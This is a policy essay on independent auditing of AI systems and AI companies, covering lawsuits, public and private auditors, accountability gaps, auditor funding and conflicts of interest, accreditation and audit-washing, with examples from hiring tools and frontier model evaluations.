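Lawmakers could leave more of the work to lawsuits. Courts can compel both sides to produce evidence, and nobody has to pay for experts until there is a dispute. Lawsuits can also reach companies outside the law a regulator enforces. In 2023, a job applicant, Derek Mobley, sued the hiring software supplier Workday over its screening tools. In 2025, a federal judge in California provisionally allowed an age discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Local Law 144 places its duties on employers, so it would not have required Workday to commission an audit.

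But an applicant has to suspect discrimination before suing, and many never learn why an employer rejected them. The Workday case took more than two years to reach that stage. Courts are valuable when a regulator does nothing, but they mostly act after the harm has occurred and examine only companies that are sued.

### Private auditors under public supervision

Private audit firms can expand faster than a government department and hire specialists at market pay. Governments already rely on them to audit company accounts. In *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), Stein, Gandhi and colleagues recommend a supervised private market for audits of AI developers' governance and security, and for black-box tests of their models.

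The main difficulty is still that auditors have an incentive to please their clients. A public supervisor can discourage leniency, but only if it understands the work. For example, it has to know that a clean result from 1,000 random queries is weak evidence that a model can resist a determined attacker. A supervisor who checked only for the required headings could have approved the bias audit whose scores were randomly generated.

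Stein and colleagues divide an audit into developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it, and note that auditing an auditor involves similar steps. The supervisor can save time and staff by repeating only a sample of audits, such as one in 20, but the staff it does use need to be at least as skilled as the auditors they check. Rules on who may call themselves an auditor can exclude some incompetent firms, but the supervisor still needs staff with these skills.

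### Building public expertise

Public auditors are independent of the organisations they audit, and they can have security clearances and legal rights of access. Stein and colleagues therefore want public bodies to take part directly in the most safety-critical tests, especially those with grey-box or white-box access. They compared audits in nine settings, including nuclear cybersecurity, aviation, medical software and company accounts. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where the risks were severe or uncertain, the checks were costly and the information was sensitive. Stein and colleagues suggest that a large jurisdiction such as the EU or the US might need hundreds of employees to audit advanced AI.

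They acknowledge that their estimate is rough, and the comparison describes how governments have organised audits but does not measure which arrangements worked best. The argument about sensitive information is still strong, because a developer has good reason to worry about showing its weights to a private firm that also works for a rival.

Hiring is the main obstacle. A small agency that recruits two machine learning specialists may have too few cases to keep them busy, and it may lose both within a year, along with most of what it knew about testing models.

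### Sharing one technical body

Regulators could instead share a technical body that lends staff, test software and computing power to whichever of them needs help. For example, a labour regulator would decide what counts as unfair hiring, and the shared body would design the test. The EU's AI Act creates a partial version of this, a scientific panel of independent experts whom national authorities can call on.

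Regulators that rely on a shared body may have to wait their turn, and its specialists may test the wrong thing if they know little about recruitment. If the body also depends on voluntary access to unreleased models, as the UK institute does, developers may share less once its staff start helping to build cases against them. Giving the body a legal right of access would largely prevent developers from holding back in this way.

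Even so, a shared body seems the best starting point for most governments, because few can afford a full team in every agency. Officials who supervise private auditors could also consult it about doubtful reports. But New York's department did not ask for the technical help available from another office. The law should therefore specify when a regulator must consult the shared body, for example before closing a complaint about an automated decision or accepting an audit based on artificial data.

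## Do audits make companies answer for their systems?

Even if an auditor shows that a hiring tool disadvantages women and a capable regulator confirms it, no one may have to explain the result or change the tool. Judging whether audits hold companies to account therefore requires a stricter definition of accountability than openness or good intentions.

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor (a person or an organisation) and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or a journalist. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and judge the answers. The actor may then face consequences, either formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as a ruined reputation. The forum doesn't have to impose consequences, but they must be possible, because otherwise the actor is only supplying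 information. Bovens was writing about European public bodies, but the definition works for companies too.

By this definition, publishing an audit report is not enough to make a company accountable, since no particular forum has to examine it. The auditor is rarely a complete forum either. Bovens points out that public audit offices can expose waste and suggest improvements but usually cannot enforce them, so they rely on parliament to put pressure on ministers. Similarly, an auditor of a language model can ask questions and reach a judgement, but a regulator, a court, a board of directors or a large customer has to impose the consequences.

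Bovens accepts that an actor can impose the obligation to answer for its conduct on itself, for example through a voluntary audit. This accountability is fragile because a company may be able to end the arrangement, as METR's terms allowed in early 2026. The White House accord asks each company to have an independent board committee that receives the auditors' reports and ensures managers fix the problems. Such a committee can be a real forum, since directors can dismiss managers, but it acts for the shareholders. President Trump called the accord morally binding, Mascellino reported, but no outside forum can enforce it.

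### Gaps around a hiring tool

Suppose the tool in the hiring example has an impact ratio of 0.67, and a rejected applicant wants to know why. The employer blames the vendor's scores, the vendor blames the provider's model, and the provider replies that its customers are responsible for hiring decisions. This is an accountability gap, in which harm has occurred but nobody has to explain it and bear the consequences. An auditor can narrow some of the gaps around such a tool, but others require a law or at least a contract.

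| Gap | What an auditor can do alone | What needs a law or a contract |
|---|---|---|
| Each company blames another | Trace the disparity to its source, given evidence from all three | A rule on who must answer to the applicant and who must repair the fault |
| Nobody outside sees how the provider uses its models internally | Point out that the audit did not cover this | A right to examine internal use |
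| Applicants do not know that software scored them | Check whether the employer sends notices and hears appeals | A duty to notify, and a right to contest the decision |
| The findings stay private | Write a report that is fit to publish | A duty to publish it or send it to a regulator |
| Nobody has to act on the findings | Recommend repairs, and test again if asked | A deadline for a response, and someone who can enforce it |

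Auditors can do most about the first gap. If an auditor shows that the model marks applicants down for gaps in employment, the provider can no longer blame the recruiters. But the evidence may belong to a company that won't cooperate. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, describe how Michigan's unemployment agency depended on an outside developer for data about its own algorithm and failed to give the state's auditors complete and timely records. Kalkar and colleagues want the law to make developers share information with auditors of products built on their models.

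For *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Costanza-Chock and colleagues surveyed 152 people who worked on or around AI audits, 56 of whom had taken part in one, and interviewed leading practitioners. Most respondents (86%) held both the vendor and its client responsible for bias in purchased tools. This view is a sensible starting point, but it does not settle who pays to fix the problem.

Auditors have a harder time examining models that companies use internally. Even a perfect audit of the hiring tool would reveal nothing about an unreleased model that the provider's staff use every day. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), OpenAI's safety framework promised outside evaluation only if the company itself decided that a deployment needed deeper testing.

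Respondents to the 2022 survey ranked a duty to notify people about automated decisions second among 13 possible regulations, behind mandatory audits. Notices matter because applicants who do not know about a tool cannot complain about it to any forum. Someone must still enforce the duty, however, and fewer than half the auditors said they checked whether an organisation's appeals process was adequate.

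Auditors often have to agree to confidentiality to get work. When Costanza-Chock and colleagues asked 43 auditors for a link to their audit process, seven provided some documentation and four provided results. Cathy O'Neil, whose firm audited HireVue, said that clients would not hire her if she demanded disclosure. A law requiring disclosure for every client would solve this problem, because no client could avoid it by choosing a more discreet auditor. Testers of frontier models face similar limits. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes an arrangement in which evaluators could publish their work after the company had reviewed and possibly redacted it, while the company wrote its own summary of their main findings.

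### What happens after a critical finding

The most direct evidence about frontier developers comes from the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), by Stephen Casper and three co-authors. They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. They classed 211 of these as adverse, meaning test results about an identifiable model or developer that might indicate a credible safety hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks.

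The researchers also set criteria for significant risk, which 179 findings met. For each one, they looked for a public statement in which the company described a specific and proportionate remedy, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and explicitly linked it to the finding. They found none for 154 (86%). Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

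This test is strict, because a company that fixed a flaw quietly, or announced the fix without crediting the evaluator, counts as not having responded. If companies had quietly dealt with half of the 154 findings, they would have acted on 102 of the 179, or 57%, so the study does not show that companies ignore most warnings. It is better evidence about accountability, because a company that says nothing about a fix has not explained its conduct to anyone, and outsiders cannot check whether the fix works.

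The Belfer researchers compared evaluators with bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concluded that formal procedures for response, repair and follow-up could help. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires platforms to respond to their auditors' recommendations.

Auditors report similar frustrations. In the survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues, 80% of auditors had recommended changes that the auditee did not make. That figure includes auditors who had only one recommendation rejected, so companies may still have accepted most of the advice. Of 43 auditors, 28 said they lacked a commitment from auditees to fix problems within a set time, and 23 lacked the power to require changes before launch. The sample is small and mostly American, and it predates ChatGPT, but the pattern fits the Belfer Center's later results.

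To find out which audits bring consequences, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, reviewed 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022 and examples of audits by journalists, campaigners, governments, law firms and consultancies. The effects of academic audits were often unclear, though some became visible over time. An audit of 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of pictures used in AI research, led to the collection's withdrawal. Academic audits tended to produce the most visible changes when they publicly criticised a named target and drew attention from the press, activists or regulators.

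Outside universities, audits by journalists led to regulatory action, lawsuits and reforms, and government audits led to fines. Foxglove, a nonprofit law firm, helped to overturn an algorithm that graded British school-leavers and to end the use of another that sorted visa applications. The effects of audits by commercial law firms and consultancies were mostly unknown, partly because those firms keep much of their work confidential.

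The comparison favours auditors who publish, since a confidential audit may lead to repairs that outsiders never see. Birhane and colleagues also chose the examples from outside academia to illustrate each field, so these examples cannot show how often such audits succeed. Still, the successful cases fit Bovens's definition well, because Foxglove could take a government to court and journalists could reach readers and regulators. An outsider with poor access to the system but a powerful forum may therefore achieve more than a contractor with full access.

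### Who pays the auditor, and who lets them in?

Auditors who depend on a company may ask easier questions or soften their conclusions. Money is the best-known cause. Kalkar and colleagues compare the market for AI evaluation with the market for credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could try another.

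A vendor that chooses its own auditor can get a misleading result even if every auditor is honest. Suppose it asks five auditors for a preliminary opinion on a flawed tool, and each has an independent 20% chance of missing the flaw. The chance that at least one misses it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The vendor can hire an auditor that missed it and publish a favourable report. A rule requiring companies to disclose every auditor they approached would make this harder to hide.

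An auditor's other contracts with a company can influence it more than the audit fee. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) recall in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions from consulting for the energy company Enron while also auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. Kalkar and colleagues would forbid auditors from selling advice or repairs to the companies they assess.

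An evaluator that refuses payment is still not fully independent, because the company controls its access. Brundage and colleagues describe today's evaluators as dependent on companies' goodwill, and want evaluators' access and finances to be secure whatever they find. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research describes a related dilemma in rating companies that withhold evidence. An assessor who makes a best guess rewards companies for hiding bad news, but one who marks them down for withholding evidence is easy to discredit. The rating project AI Lab Watch gave Google a poor score on security because the company had disclosed little, and some people at Google DeepMind took the ratings less seriously as a result. The grade that Kim and colleagues reserve for cases where the assessor lacks enough access avoids both problems, as long as customers and regulators do not treat it as a pass.

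Staff also move between AI companies and the organizations that evaluate them. Koivula and Tlaie note that evaluators who used to work for an AI company may own shares they cannot yet sell, and that others may later take jobs at companies they assessed. Kalkar and colleagues add that evaluators and developers often belong to the same social and professional circles, and may share assumptions about which risks matter. A disclosure form would not reveal these shared assumptions.

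In 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum proposed minimum conditions for independent work, covering model access, pay that depends on results, and recusal (stepping aside because of a conflict of interest), according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026). Recusal works when an evaluator owns shares, but does little when an evaluator hopes for a job offer next year. A cooling-off period would help, but it would shrink an already small pool of qualified people.

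*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced the 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that 68% were internal. The same few outside evaluators appeared repeatedly, and some received money from developers they had helped to assess. The study included only ties that evaluators and funders had disclosed, so there may be more.

### Four remedies

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Problem it leaves |
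|---|---|---|
| Pooled funding | The auditee chooses and pays the auditor | The auditee still controls access |
| Accreditation | Unqualified people can call themselves auditors | A qualified auditor can still do a poor audit |
| A public overseer | Nobody checks the auditors' work | The auditee may still ignore the findings |
| Protection from liability | Auditors fear lawsuits, and companies fear what an audit may reveal | Less reason to be careful |

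Pooled funding would stop AI companies from choosing and paying their own auditors. Koivula and Tlaie propose that leading AI companies each pay about 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. In 2025, they estimated this at $10 million to $50 million per company. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them. A contribution of $10 million would pay for up to ten audits at Brundage and colleagues' second assurance level, based on their price estimates.

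A voluntary fund depends on its members' goodwill. Kalkar and colleagues point to Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about online posts. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board, but the board relies on the company for more money when that runs out. They therefore propose compulsory contributions, like the fees that drug companies pay towards the US Food and Drug Administration's reviews. Part of the fund would be a protected reserve for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original evaluators could veto. Kalkar and colleagues work in AI evaluation and could benefit from such a fund, but compulsory fees do address the dependence on goodwill, which is the main weakness of voluntary ones.

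How long funding lasts matters as well as who provides it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) argues that grants for single projects can pay for good evaluations, but not for a team that follows a model through its updates. None of the African cases it examined clearly combined dedicated computing power, a permanent team and a mandate lasting several years.

Accreditation means that a recognised body checks whether an organisation is competent to do audits, while certification usually applies to individuals. Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025), in *Going pro?*, interviewed 15 experts in AI assurance and related work, who broadly agreed that practitioners need technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience of managing risk, but disagreed about who should accredit or certify them. In a survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues, accreditation was among the three lowest-ranked of 13 regulations.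 Critics worried that it would become a rubber stamp, or would exclude journalists and community groups that had exposed harmful systems.

A register like California's identifies auditors without testing their competence. Kalkar and colleagues want a practical test where examiners slip simulated cases into an auditor's normal work. The auditing games described earlier could supply such cases. Accreditation would also cover only defined types of work, so a specialist in classroom software would not automatically be accredited to audit a model's hacking abilities.

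**A public overseer** would check auditors' work after they had qualified. The United States created one for financial auditing, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, in 2002 after the Enron scandal. It inspects samples of audits and can discipline the firms that conducted them. Public companies and brokers have to fund it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission approves its budget.

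Kalkar and colleagues would give an AI overseer a similar role. It would review a random sample of audits, as well as those with high stakes or a credible complaint. If a conclusion lacked support, the auditor would have to do more testing at its own expense, and it could lose its status after repeated failures. This is probably the most useful of the four remedies against lenient auditors, because it penalises careless favourable reports. But American companies still choose and pay their own financial auditors, so an overseer reduces that conflict of interest without removing it. An AI overseer would also need skilled staff, which many regulators lack.

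**Protection from liability** can cover the auditor or the company, and each raises different problems. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the draft Great American AI Act would shield licensed verifiers from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. A small evaluator might need some protection before criticising a company that could bankrupt it in court, but this shield would also cover gross negligence. A narrower rule could stop an audited company from suing over honest findings while letting people who relied on a negligent report claim damages.

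Fear of liability discourages companies from having their systems audited. Several people told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that lawyers preferred not to know whether a model discriminated, because knowing would make the company easier to sue. Connecticut's pilot scheme, passed in May 2026, tries to change that incentive by letting companies use a successful verification as supporting evidence in civil cases. Full immunity would go too far, because an audit could then remove one of the few consequences a company faces. Koivula and Tlaie want the law to assign responsibility for harm clearly, so that insurers have a reason to offer lower premiums to companies that pass independent assessments.

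### Could the rules entrench a few firms?

Large companies can bear the cost of these remedies more easily. A $1 million audit takes 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that earns $500 million, but 10% for one that earns $10 million. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that assurance may become too expensive for smaller developers. The warning is more notable because Desai heads a firm that sells AI assurance, though the firm also gains if more companies can afford its services. Illinois avoids the problem for small developers by exempting them, but a small hiring vendor might still lose customers who insist on an audit.

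The market for auditors could also narrow. Only a few private organisations specialise in testing frontier models, and strict entry rules written around their methods would make it hard for others to join. In financial auditing, the collapse of Arthur Andersen left four firms to audit most large American companies. An overseer will hesitate to close one of four firms, so the threat of losing a licence becomes less credible.

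Kalkar and colleagues would adjust the requirements to the auditor's size, let small firms work in groups, and spend part of the pooled fund on training and newcomers. Lawmakers can also require accreditation only for audits that the law mandates, so that journalists and academics can test systems without permission. These measures would reduce the risk of entrenchment, but the deepest audits would still be expensive.

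### Audit-washing

A superficial audit may be worse than none if people rely on it. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* uses "audit-washing" for cases where a company gains credit from an audit without doing the work to meet a standard. It cites the privacy assessments that the US Federal Trade Commission requires in some settlements. These assessments measure a company against its own goals. Google submitted one that suggested perfect compliance, even though courts ruled against some of its services during the same period. Audits of a frontier developer's own safety framework could fail in the same way.

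Desai warns that customers may mistake a narrow finding for a broad endorsement, especially if the audit's agreed scope left out major risks. The White House accord makes this more likely because it does not define who may do the assessments or what makes an assessor independent. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality.

Even a thorough and critical audit can improve a company's image without making it answer for its systems. Facebook, now called Meta, commissioned a civil rights audit in 2018 after pressure from Congress and campaigners. The auditors' scathing final report in 2020 described some of the company's decisions as significant setbacks for civil rights. Facebook promised to adopt more of the proposals but said it would not make every change, and no outside forum had the power to compel it to. A whistleblower's disclosures the following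 year renewed many of the same criticisms.

The essay *why ai evaluation regimes are bad* makes the more radical argument that evaluation organisations reverse the burden of proof, because they let companies continue until somebody shows that a particular system is dangerous. It also notes that the UK AI Security Institute does not regard its evaluations as comprehensive assessments of safety. This is a fair criticism of a policy that relies on voluntary tests alone. But the burden of proof depends on the law, and a legislature could require companies to prove safety before release and use audits to check the proof. With present methods, such a rule might keep the most capable models off the market, so elected politicians, not auditors, should decide whether to adopt it.

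Defenders of imperfect audits reply that nobody can build a good inspection system without practice. Brundage and colleagues treat existing assessments as a foundation for more rigorous ones. Koivula and Tlaie cite Germany's TÜV inspection bodies, which began when more than 20 entrepreneurs formed an association to inspect steam boilers after a fatal explosion in 1865. Boilers are a favourable example for this argument because an explosion clearly shows that an inspection failed, whereas a model can discriminate for years before anybody notices.

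The case for imperfect audits is strongest when auditors publish what they did. Critics could compare Facebook's later conduct with the 2020 report because it was public, and later auditors can learn from a published method even if its first use was clumsy. People outside the two firms involved learn much less from a confidential audit. Weak audits do the most damage when they replace another safeguard, for example if an employer stops reviewing rejected applications because the hiring tool has passed.
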